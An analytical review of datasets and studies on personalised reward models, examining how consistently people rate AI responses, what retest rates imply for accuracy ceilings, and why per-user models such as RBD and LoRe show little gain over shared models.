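*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers asked for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two answers from that model. PRISM links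 every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and researchers have since fitted per-user reward models to the data.

Kirk and colleagues used a slider because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer, and because scores can be turned into rankings but not vice versa. They acknowledge that the slider is harder to use than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

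PluriHarms contains ratings of requests rather than answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They chose the prompts from a larger set, in which an AI model had rewritten each of several thousand requests in eleven versions that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Most of the 150 came from the middle of that range, and at most two were based on the same original request.

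PluriHarms also provides evidence that personalisation improves predictions. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it received the group's average ratings instead. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so we can't tell how close 19.6 is to the smallest possible error. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether a person generally gives high or low scores, and that would not help predict which of two prompts they consider worse.

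### Counting inconsistent pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues found repeats using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that had a similarity score of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no prompt appears twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

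| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Raters with at least one inconsistent pair | 103 (26.6%) | 91 (91%) |

The paper also gives a median inconsistency rate per rater, 56.4% for PRISM. This can't be the median for the raters in the table. The percentages imply that about 388 people produced the 683 pairs, and only 103 of those people were ever inconsistent, so the median rate would be zero. The 56.4% probably comes from a larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. PRISM's inconsistency rate can therefore appear to be 20% or 55%, depending on which pairs the analyst includes. In PluriHarms, the average rater was inconsistent on 2.4 of about 6.7 pairs.

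The 15-point threshold is also less strict than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores, and they say a gap this large goes beyond ordinary noise. But if those differences follow a bell curve, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation even if they are all ordinary noise.

### Similar prompts, different answers

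Many of the inconsistent pairs involve different texts. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs have identical prompts, but only 65 also have identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the rater scored two texts that differed at least slightly. A rater who gives one answer 80 and a different answer to the same question 50 may simply prefer the first, and the ratings are meant to measure such preferences.

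The problem is worse in PluriHarms, whose creators deliberately wrote similar prompts with different levels of harm. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning. In the other four, they judged one prompt more harmful and expected raters to score it higher. In one of these four pairs, the less harmful prompt asks how a particular school records and shares grades, and the more harmful one asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. Raters scored the second prompt 23 points higher on average.

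The count of 240 nevertheless includes such differences as inconsistencies. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher (derived here from the paper's detailed results). Without these cases, the rate falls from 36% to about 20%.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report a stricter count that avoids this mistake. It counts only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between other prompts. By this standard, 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) are inconsistent.

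Prompts classed as equivalent may not seem equivalent to the people rating them. In the most striking example, a rater scored one request for help with dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and another at 0. The first openly mentions ignoring alarms, while the second refers to maximising power output. Raters as a group scored the first 15 points higher, so the wording seems to have affected how harmful the request looked. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would help.

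### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. Two come from older research on surveys and decisions.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same policy questions again, many of their new answers barely correlated with the old ones. He concluded that many of the answers were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

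In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described constructed preferences, which people work out when asked, like Ruth's changing choice between a warm reply and a blunt one. These preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option over another but gave the rejected one a higher value when they had to put a number on each.

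The third type is a measurement artefact, where the rater misunderstood the task or did not read the text. The fourth is a genuine preference, which may still be a little unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these types to the 44 PRISM pairs in which the same person gave different scores to the same response from the same model.

| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
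| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The score for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is probably meaningless, since it is hard to imagine an opinion of it that would lead someone to use the whole scale. The greeting also shows that the table may represent only a few people, because three ratings by one person make three inconsistent pairs.

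Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the pairs involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They consider this evidence that the types are meaningful. But they classified a pair as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a plausible preference about its content, so they would find a strong relationship between content and type even if the raters' reasons were quite different. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

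*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) offers more direct evidence that such preferences are weakly held. Wu asked people to compare unfamiliar texts and secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This figure is not a reversal rate, because someone who misses a swap might still make their original choice if asked again.

The difference between a non-attitude and a constructed preference affects what researchers should do about a low ceiling, but not the ceiling itself, which depends only on how often a rater picks each response. Researchers could leave out greetings, on which nobody has a view, but for a constructed preference it makes more sense to ask a more specific question, such as which answer is more accurate.

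### Why these ratings do not give a ceiling

The 44 identical repeats alone cannot provide a retest rate for setting a ceiling on accuracy, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores differed by at least 15 points. The calculation also requires the number of identical repeats whose scores differed by less. Given the other published counts, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 547, so the share of identical repeats scored less than 15 points apart could be anywhere from 0% to 93% (derived here).

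Some of the 44 may not come from separate occasions, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them that way. After the opening message, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. One participant thanked the model for helpful advice and scored the same reply, which mentioned investing money, at both 100 and 50. This person probably saw two identical replies together, rather than having the same exchange in two conversations, and marked one down because they thought they were meant to pick a favourite. In four of the published examples, one score is exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, this might also mean that the person never moved it.

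Even the repeated ratings from different conversations were probably made close together, since the whole task took an average of 70 minutes. They can reveal slips and passing impressions, but they are little evidence of how often people change their minds over days or weeks.

A more basic problem, as with star ratings, is that scores can change without a change in preference. If a harsh mood lowers Ruth's scores for two responses by 20 points each, both scores count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule, but she still prefers the same response. Her preference can also reverse while her scores barely change. If she gives responses A and B 52 and 50 on Monday and 49 and 51 on Thursday, both scores count as consistent, even though she now prefers B.

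One inconsistency rate can therefore correspond to very different retest rates. Suppose each of Ruth's scores contains independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two scores for the same response will differ by at least 15 points about 29% of the time. How often she ranks two responses the same way depends on how far apart they are on average (these figures are also derived here):

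| Average gap between the two responses | Same ranking both times |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 51% |
| 20 points | 86% |
| 40 points | More than 99% |

To calculate a retest rate from slider scores, an analyst would need people to score the same two responses twice, and would then check whether each person ranked them the same way both times. That rate might not apply to direct choices between the responses, because Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants sometimes chose one option but put a higher value on the other.

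### Do consistent raters see more harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for signs of inconsistency across all 150 PluriHarms prompts. They used three AI models to sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

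A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratios were below 1. People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than everyone else's, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Because less consistent raters are more permissive, Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not neutral noise.

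But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, some of which deserve different scores. Someone who gives different scores to a question about preventing self-harm and a request for dangerous instructions will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90. Strict raters may also have low ratios because many of their scores in the most harmful themes are close to 100. The measure of user coherence in film ratings had a similar weakness, since it partly reflected how much of the scale people used.

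If inconsistent raters do tend to be more permissive, removing them would leave a stricter group of users. A shared model trained on the remaining labels would then reflect that group's preferences, even if its measured accuracy rose.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much this could matter by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with a cut-off of 50. They report that dropping the less consistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts, but their detailed results show changes for only 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the more consistent half voted alone. Labels changed for 11 prompts when the less consistent half voted alone. The two counts total 28 (18.7%), so the published percentage seems to combine both comparisons.

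Some of these changes would probably have happened with any smaller group of raters, because the dataset is full of borderline prompts, where a small shift in who votes can change the result. Comparing the two halves with randomly chosen halves would show how many changes were due to consistency.

It would also be hard to identify inconsistent raters in advance. Age, education, politics, experience of online abuse and several psychological measures had little or no relationship with the inconsistency ratio. Differences between themes accounted for over four times as much of the variance in that ratio as differences between raters. Li and colleagues found that traits did help to predict the harm ratings themselves, although on their own they explained only about 2% of the variation. For example, people with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings. A user's profile may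 therefore help to predict their views without helping to predict how reliably they will express them.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for the inconsistent ratings, because the PluriHarms analysis excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. They also argue that inattention should affect every kind of prompt, not mainly those where the wording matters.

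The results for the three supposedly equivalent pairs partly support this reply. When both prompts asked for harmless public information about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for the pair about security research and 24% for the pair about nuclear reactors. If people had moved the slider at random on some prompts, large gaps should have been about equally common for all three pairs, so random answers probably explain only a small part of the difference. Skimming is harder to rule out. A person who skims a question about bankers' degrees will still see that it is harmless, but may miss the detail that makes a technical request alarming.

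The reply is weaker for PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention would not produce non-attitudes for greetings and constructed preferences for moral questions, but they used the content to assign those types.

Another objection is that researchers could keep the unstable labels and model the noise better. Reward models usually treat errors as random, so that they cancel out over many labels, but the errors in the taxonomy often depend on the wording of a prompt or the design of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that future noise models could include these patterns, and that behavioural science can help researchers decide which ones to look for.

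Like a habit of picking the left-hand response, a predictable effect of wording need not lower the ceiling on measured accuracy. If people reliably rate a dangerous request as less harmful when it uses technical language, a model that reads the request can learn to predict their lower ratings.

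## People judging answers built from their own memories

Unlike PRISM, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, had people compare the same two AI responses twice by design and tested a model on the same kind of choice.

Participants used a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to get a summary of what the assistant knew about them and a list of their recent questions, then added events from the past month. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with memories drawn from this material and once without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, and the labels did not reveal which answer used the memories. The researchers favoured pairs in which the memories had made a substantial difference, and kept 821 judgments from 87 people.

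People did not consistently prefer the answers that used their memories. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memories, the assistant had to ask what "them" meant. With memories that mentioned a Spider-Man trilogy, it suggested one film per night, and the participant slightly preferred that answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation. The answer with memories scheduled the work for noon, when that person is most productive, but the participant thought the answer without memories was much better.

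### Repeating the choice after three days

Ten people judged 75 of the comparisons again three days later. The first time, they had rated one response "much better" or "slightly better" than the other in all 75.

| First preference | Same side three days later | 95% interval | Ceiling from the observed rate | Ceiling allowing for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 74–85% | 60–91% |
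| Slight | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 59–71% | 50–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 68–80% | 57–87% |

The counts come from the paper, and the intervals and ceilings are derived here. The intervals treat the 75 comparisons as independent, although all 75 came from the same ten people. If some people are much more consistent than others, the result depends heavily on which ten took part, and asking each of them about more pairs would not fix that.

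The intervals should be wider the more people's true retest rates differ. Among Abercrombie's crowdworkers, these rates seemed to vary by only about three points, which would widen the intervals by almost nothing. If they vary by 15 points, close to the spread in the first kidney study, the interval grows to about 53–80% for all comparisons and 57–86% for strong preferences. Ten people are too few to show which amount of variation is closer to the truth.

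The ten may also have been unusual, since strong preferences made up 61% of their first answers but 43% of the preferences in the main data (291 of 673). Reweighting the two retest rates to match the main data's share of strong preferences lowers the overall rate from 68% to 65%, and the ceiling to 65–78%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also does not state how it counted cases where someone chose "about the same" the second time. If it counted them as failures to repeat the choice, the retest rate is too low for setting a ceiling on a test that has no ties. For example, if four of the 12 strong preferences that people did not repeat had become ties, excluding those four would raise the retest rate from 74% to 81%, and the ceiling to 81–89%.

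Memory may also have raised the rate more than in other retests, because people probably remember how they judged an answer about their own Spider-Man films better than how they judged an answer to a stranger's question.

### Stated strength as a predictor of consistency

The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +37 points. Accounting for the fact that the comparisons come from only ten people would probably widen it. The evidence that stronger preferences are more repeatable comes mainly from other research.

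The best evidence comes from choices between gambles. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) used 20 pairs of gambles to estimate how much each person valued different sums of money, then tested the consistency of their choices on 37 other pairs. People reversed their choices more often when the two gambles were worth nearly the same to them. Using separate pairs matters because otherwise the same reversals could make a preference look both weak and inconsistent.

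*Sources of confidence in value-based choice* found something similar when people rated items twice and then chose between them. Their choices were more likely to match their ratings when the items' ratings were further apart, and less likely when they had rated the same item differently each time. How repeatable a choice is therefore depends on more than the difference in value between the items.

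These studies inferred the strength of a preference from choices or ratings. Asking people to state it may work less well, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". *ResponseRank* (2025) used preference strength to train reward models. When it measured strength by how much four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. When it used the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear", the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The paper attributes this partly to noise in the self-reports, although an uneven mix of labels also limited what the model could learn from them.

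*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) tested stated preference strength on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators compare the same responses. When all the other annotators favoured the same response, the remaining annotator agreed 96.35% of the time if the others' preferences were weak and 100% of the time if they were moderate or strong.

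That is agreement between people, not one person's consistency on a retest. It is also suspiciously high, since none of 3,929 held-out annotators disagreed with a moderate or strong preference. The same pattern would appear if the dataset's creators had removed comparisons on which annotators' scores differed widely, so it is weak evidence about how people behave.

### The model's 72.8%

The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* represents each pair of responses by twelve features. Some concern only the responses, such as their relative length and number of headings. Others concern the memories, such as whether they justify the assumptions a response makes about the user. The researchers fit the feature weights to some participants' choices and test the model on other participants.

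On the 291 strong preferences, the model was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% when GPT-5.2 simply judged which response the user would prefer. The paper describes 72.8% as approaching the retest consistency of 73.9%, which makes it sound as if the model has almost no room to improve.

But the true ceiling could be higher than 73.9%, which is the lowest value the observed retest rate allows. The model is 12 points short if the ceiling is 85%, and about one point short if it is 74%. Sampling error makes a one-point gap uninterpretable, because the model's score has an interval of roughly 67–78%.

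A ceiling of 85% also would not prove that anyone could build a much better model. Ruth might prefer one schedule because she has a train to catch, a fact that appears in neither her memories nor the responses.

Another problem with the upper limit is that the formula assumes both answers are equally noisy, but the researchers sorted the pairs by the strength of the first answer only. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* describes the Self-Consistency Model, which predicts that people feel more confident when they give their usual answer than when they give their rarer one. If so, choosing strong labels selects occasions when people gave their usual answer, as well as pairs they felt strongly about.

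For example, suppose Ruth has a usual choice on every pair. She calls 43% of her choices strong, and 95% of those match her usual choice. Only 63% of the choices she calls slight do. She would then repeat about 74% of her strong choices and 57% of her slight ones, very close to the rates in the study. Under the formula, the ceiling for her strong choices would be 74–85%, but a perfect model would match 95% of them (derived here).

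The lower limit of 74% still holds despite this problem, apart from sampling error, but the upper limit does not. To estimate the ceiling properly, the researchers could use only the repeats in which both answers were strong. For Ruth, the two answers would agree in about 90% of those repeats, giving a ceiling of 90–95%. However, with only 46 strong first answers, there may be few such repeats.

The model was 88.8% accurate on the quarter of pairs about which it was most certain. This is consistent with a ceiling of 85%, which is an average over all strong pairs, some of which may be easier than others. But the result doesn't show that the pairs differ in difficulty. The quarter contains only about 73 pairs, so the model could easily have scored 88.8% by luck even if the best possible accuracy on each pair were 85%.

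### What the memories add

The model uses one set of weights for everyone. If two users had identical memories, asked the same question and received the same two answers, the model would make the same prediction for both, even if one loved personal touches and the other found them creepy. It is not quite a shared model, because its predictions vary with the memories it receives, but it has not learned any individual's taste, so its score is not a personalisation gain.

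Its lead over the simplest baseline, which scores 55.0% by always choosing the answer without memories, isn't one either. People's preferences depended on which of the three AI systems had written the answers. A rule that always picked the more popular side for each system would have matched 187 of the 291 choices, or 64.3% (derived here from the paper's separate results for each system). This rule relies on hindsight, but it uses no information about the user and still recovers about half of the model's lead.

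It is more useful to compare the model with a version that uses only response features. That version scored 67.0%, so adding the memory features gained 5.8 points, or about 17 pairs. That gain would be statistically significant only if the two versions made different predictions on fewer than about 75 pairs, and allowing for several pairs from the same person would make the test stricter.

Even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with personal taste. The memory features mostly describe whether a response uses personal information sensibly, which a stranger who had read the memories could also judge. Giving the model a different participant's memories would show whether the gain depends on having the right person's memories. Testing for personal taste would require weights that differ between users, but the 87 participants gave an average of only 3.3 strong preferences each, far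 too few to fit twelve weights per person.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a cleaner test of what memory adds, comparing how well the same language models predict users' choices with and without a list of facts from each user's earlier conversations. Across three models and two datasets, adding the list changed accuracy by −1.9 to +4.4 points and lowered it in three of the six cases. Most of the six changes were within the margin of error.

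### Leaving out slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests only on strong preferences, which leaves out 57% of the preferences people expressed. On the reweighted figures, this raises the estimated ceiling from 65–78% to 74–85%. It also means the test measures whether the model can identify the answer a user clearly prefers, not how often it will predict her choice overall.

The narrower question is better for some purposes. Giving Ruth the answer she likes slightly less does her little harm, so it makes sense to concentrate on the cases she cares about. But an assistant cannot know in advance which pairs those will be. If the model were right about 58% of slight preferences, its accuracy over both kinds would be about 64%, not 72.8%. A paper that reports only the higher number should not compare it with results on unfiltered data.

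Filtering out slight preferences could make a personalisation gain larger or smaller. If people feel strongly mainly about matters of personal taste, such as whether an assistant should mention their private life, the filter will make differences between users easier to detect. If they feel strongly mainly when one answer is plainly bad, a shared model will do well on the remaining pairs and a per-user model will add little. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants judged only answers to their own questions.

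PersonalRewardBench, introduced with *SynthesizeMe!*, also drops pairs of PRISM responses that the user scored less than 10% apart, and *P-GenRM* (2026) tests its personalised reward model on the same PRISM set. A second filter in the benchmark keeps only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagree. This removes many pairs that are easy for a shared model, so a per-user model's advantage may be larger on the benchmark than in ordinary use.

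Removing pairs with small score gaps does not reliably remove near-ties, because each score is noisy. Suppose Ruth's average scores for two responses are two points apart, and each score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. On about 48% of days, her scores will differ by at least 10 points and the pair will stay in the test set. On those days, she will favour the response with the higher average only 59% of the time, compared with 56% with no filter. If the averages are 20 points apart, the filter raises that figure from 92% to 98% (derived here).

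## Whether per-user models beat a shared model on real people

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included a retest but did not fit per-user models. Studies that did fit them did not ask people to judge the same items again. Some of these studies report that per-user models improve predictions, while others find no benefit. Without retests, it is hard to know whether a better per-user model would have helped in the studies that found no benefit.

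### A personal part that added nothing

The clearest negative result comes from Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the per-user model from Eldagla and colleagues. It extends the approach proposed in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which learns a few scoring rules from everybody's choices and then learns how much weight each user gives to each rule. A new user therefore needs only a few new weights.

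In RBD, an existing reward model converts each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and every scoring rule is a weighted sum of those numbers. A user's score for a response is:

score = sum over rules of (shared weight + personal weight) × (response's score on that rule)

Suppose one rule rewards warmth and another rewards brevity, with shared weights of 0.5 and 1. A long, warm reply scores 2 for warmth and 0 for brevity, so its total is 1. A short, blunt reply scores 0 and 2, so its total is 2, and the shared model predicts that people will choose it. If Ruth's personal weights add 1 to warmth and subtract 0.2 from brevity, the totals become 3 and 1.6, and the model predicts that she will choose the warm reply. (The rules that RBD really learns need not match any quality with a name.)

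Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Their Community Alignment sample had 200 people, who each judged a median of 225 pairs of responses in English. RBD predicted about 67% of the held-out choices, three percentage points more than the reward model it started from. Removing the personal weights changed that accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the improvement came from training on these people's choices as a group rather than from the personal weights.

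The ±0.0019 measures variation between training runs and doesn't include the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of choices. If the personal weights changed the prediction on 5% of the 9,010 test pairs, the 95% interval would be about ±0.5 percentage points (derived here). The true interval is probably wider, because several pairs can come from the same choice. Even so, RBD is very unlikely to have gained two points or more.

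Training penalises large personal weights, which could have suppressed a real gain, but removing the penalty made no difference. There was also no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. On both datasets, another randomly chosen user's weights predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own weights did.

Personal weights didn't improve accuracy for new users either. Eldagla and colleagues learned the rules and shared weights from 140 people, then fitted personal weights for 60 others. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices, compared with 65.4% for personal weights learned from five comparisons and 66.1% for those learned from fifty. The drop at five comparisons is no larger than the variation between runs, but we would expect it if the personal weights were fitting noise.

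### Planted preferences without realistic noise

These results could also mean that RBD cannot detect personal preferences at all. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls in which they planted the preferences themselves.

The first control used 60 invented users, who each liked some qualities in a response and disliked others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses, and all the invented users judged pairs of them. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. In one test, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52% of the choices correctly, while RBD's weights for each user predicted 91%.

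The second control used real responses from PRISM but altered the numbers that represent them, so that two groups of users seemed to have opposite tastes. RBD's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 comparisons per user.

Neither control had realistic noise. The invented users always chose the response that scored higher on a fixed formula, and Eldagla and colleagues discarded pairs with close scores. Anyone who knew the formula could predict every choice, so the accuracy ceiling was 100%. The PRISM control also gave each user a constant preference, with no random reversals described.

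The preference planted in PRISM was also extremely strong. Even the weaker of the two reported strengths was half the typical distance between two responses. That distance is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so two responses typically differ by only about 1/64 of it along a randomly chosen direction. The weaker planted difference was therefore about 32 times the typical difference along one direction (derived here).

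RBD can find strong, perfectly consistent preferences, but it might miss a modest preference in someone who reverses a third of her choices. If each label has a 20% chance of being reversed, a user repeats her choice on a retest 68% of the time, and learning a weak preference with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many labels. A real user's 225 comparisons would then give about as much information as 80 noise-free ones (derived here). A more demanding control would keep the near-ties and draw each invented choice at random using realistic choice probabilities.

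### Four possible explanations

Label noise shrinks measured gains, but noise that affected all pairs equally could not have hidden a large gain in Community Alignment. RBD's shared part predicts 67% of choices there, so at most 33% of the labels can contradict a user's settled preference. At that noise level, a true gain of six points would still appear as about two. Noise could hide much more if users' tastes differ mainly on pairs where each user is nearly indifferent.

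Noise also makes personal weights harder to learn, so the number of labels per user matters. The median Community Alignment user had about 135 pairs for training after the researchers set aside 40% for validation and testing. One choice among four responses can produce three pairs, so those 135 pairs may represent only about 45 decisions. PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per user. The users with the most data showed no gain, but this is only weak evidence against too few labels being the explanation, because those users did not have much more data than the median.

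People may barely differ in their preferences between these particular responses, which is quite plausible for PRISM. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to express similar values, so users with different values often have nothing to disagree about when responses are generated independently. In their tests, only 15% of ordinary sets of four responses included one that reflected traditional values. When they asked one model for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, which should therefore reveal personal differences better than PRISM. However, using only English-language comparisons probably removed some of the differences between countries.

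Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found wide variation in the values expressed in the responses they chose. Some of that variation is probably noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about seven would have concerned each of the two main value dimensions. Even if everyone picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 (derived here). People surely differ in their values, but the spread of scores from a single round of choices overstates how much.

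The remaining possibility is that users differ in ways RBD cannot express. Its personal part can only reweight a few rules based on numbers from one frozen reward model. If those numbers do not capture what Ruth cares about, more data about her will not help. LoRe shows that even a small restriction can matter a great deal. Its weights can't be negative, so with a single rule it can't represent two users with opposite tastes. On the invented users, it scored 51% with one rule, while RBD, which allows negative weights, scored 89%.

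A more flexible model did make a small gain on PRISM, scoring 61.8% compared with 60.1% for a shared model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retrained the whole underlying language model and represented each user's tastes as a range of possibilities rather than a single set of weights. On TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, their model scored 62.9% against 60.9%.

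These gains may not come from personal information. The per-user model was also trained with a different method, which gives less influence to comparisons on which its scoring rules disagree. When Lee and colleagues replaced that method with the standard one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared model's. A cleaner test would give every user the same weights and change nothing else, as Eldagla and colleagues did.

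Scarce data and similar responses could be enough to explain the null result on PRISM. On Community Alignment, all four explanations remain possible, and a retest would narrow them down. For example, if users repeated only 60% of their choices, the per-user ceiling would be at most 72%, so no model could beat a shared model that already scores 67% by more than five points.

If users instead agreed with themselves 85% of the time and with one another 60% of the time, the per-user ceiling would be at least 85% and the shared ceiling at most 72%. Per-user models would then have room to beat a shared model by at least 12 points, so their failure to gain any would have to be due to too little data or the wrong kind of model. Only collecting more labels or trying other models could show which. Community Alignment has more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged, so researchers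 could already estimate agreement between users, but they would still need a measure of self-agreement.

### When a score is too high

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe improved the accuracy of preference predictions, including for new users. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found an error in its data preparation. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore pick the chosen response from the formatting alone.

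LoRe's held-out accuracy, apparently on PRISM, fell from about 98% to about 59% when Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically. That was no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. The LoRe team told them privately that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. Lee and colleagues later measured LoRe at 60.0% on PRISM, almost the same accuracy as their shared model.

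Testing on held-out data did not expose the mistake, because the held-out responses had the same brackets. Comparing the score with a noise ceiling would have exposed it. A model can predict 98% of choices only if users repeat at least 96% of them when asked again (derived here). People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of theirs, so a 98% score on choices like these is far more likely to come from a leak than from a model that predicts people's preferences well.

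This check can miss smaller leaks, which can inflate a score without pushing it above the ceiling. If only 30% of the pairs had contained the brackets, a model that was correct on 59% of the other pairs would have scored about 71%. That is below the highest possible ceiling for a retest rate of 68%, so the check would not have caught the leak.

The error did not necessarily create a false personalisation gain, because a shared model could have used the brackets just as easily. It could also have hidden a real gain, since two models that both score 98% have almost no room to differ. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected code that used an arbitrary part of the original reward model as its reference instead of the part that produces the scores. Both corrections changed the baseline's results, so earlier comparisons with LoRe may need checking.

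On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, because it had memorised its training data, including the noise. RBD predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones.

### Studies that find gains

Other studies compare predictions based on a person's own judgments with predictions based on other people's. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict an annotator's new judgments from examples of past ones. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studied when people would let an AI agent buy something for them without asking. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets.

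| Study and data | Users | What the study compared | Result | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, chatbot replies | 32 real annotators | Own examples with other annotators' | +2.8 points (harmlessness), +4.4 (helpfulness) | None |
| Shimizu and colleagues, purchases | 15 real people playing given shoppers | Own labels with others' pooled labels | Median of about 72%, against 30–68% | None |
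| *P-GenRM*, filtered PRISM | Real | Per-user model with shared model | 65.3%, against 63.3% | None reported |
| Dong and colleagues, TL;DR | 5 real annotators | Several per-user methods with a shared model | Little difference | None |
| Dong and colleagues, P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM | Simulated | Several per-user methods with a shared model | Large gains for the best methods | Perfect consistency by design |

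In PersonaJudge, annotators compared two replies to a conversation and chose one of them or "neutral". For each prediction, the language model received one to eight examples from the same annotator, sometimes with the annotator's spoken explanation of each judgment. The control used the same model and the same number of examples, but the examples came from other annotators. This is a better test of whether personal information helps than a comparison with a model given no examples, because any annotator's examples may help to explain the task.

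Random reversals cannot explain the advantage of using an annotator's own examples, because a random slip on one pair does not help predict the next judgment. A mood that lasts through a session could explain some of the advantage if the examples and test judgments came from the same session.

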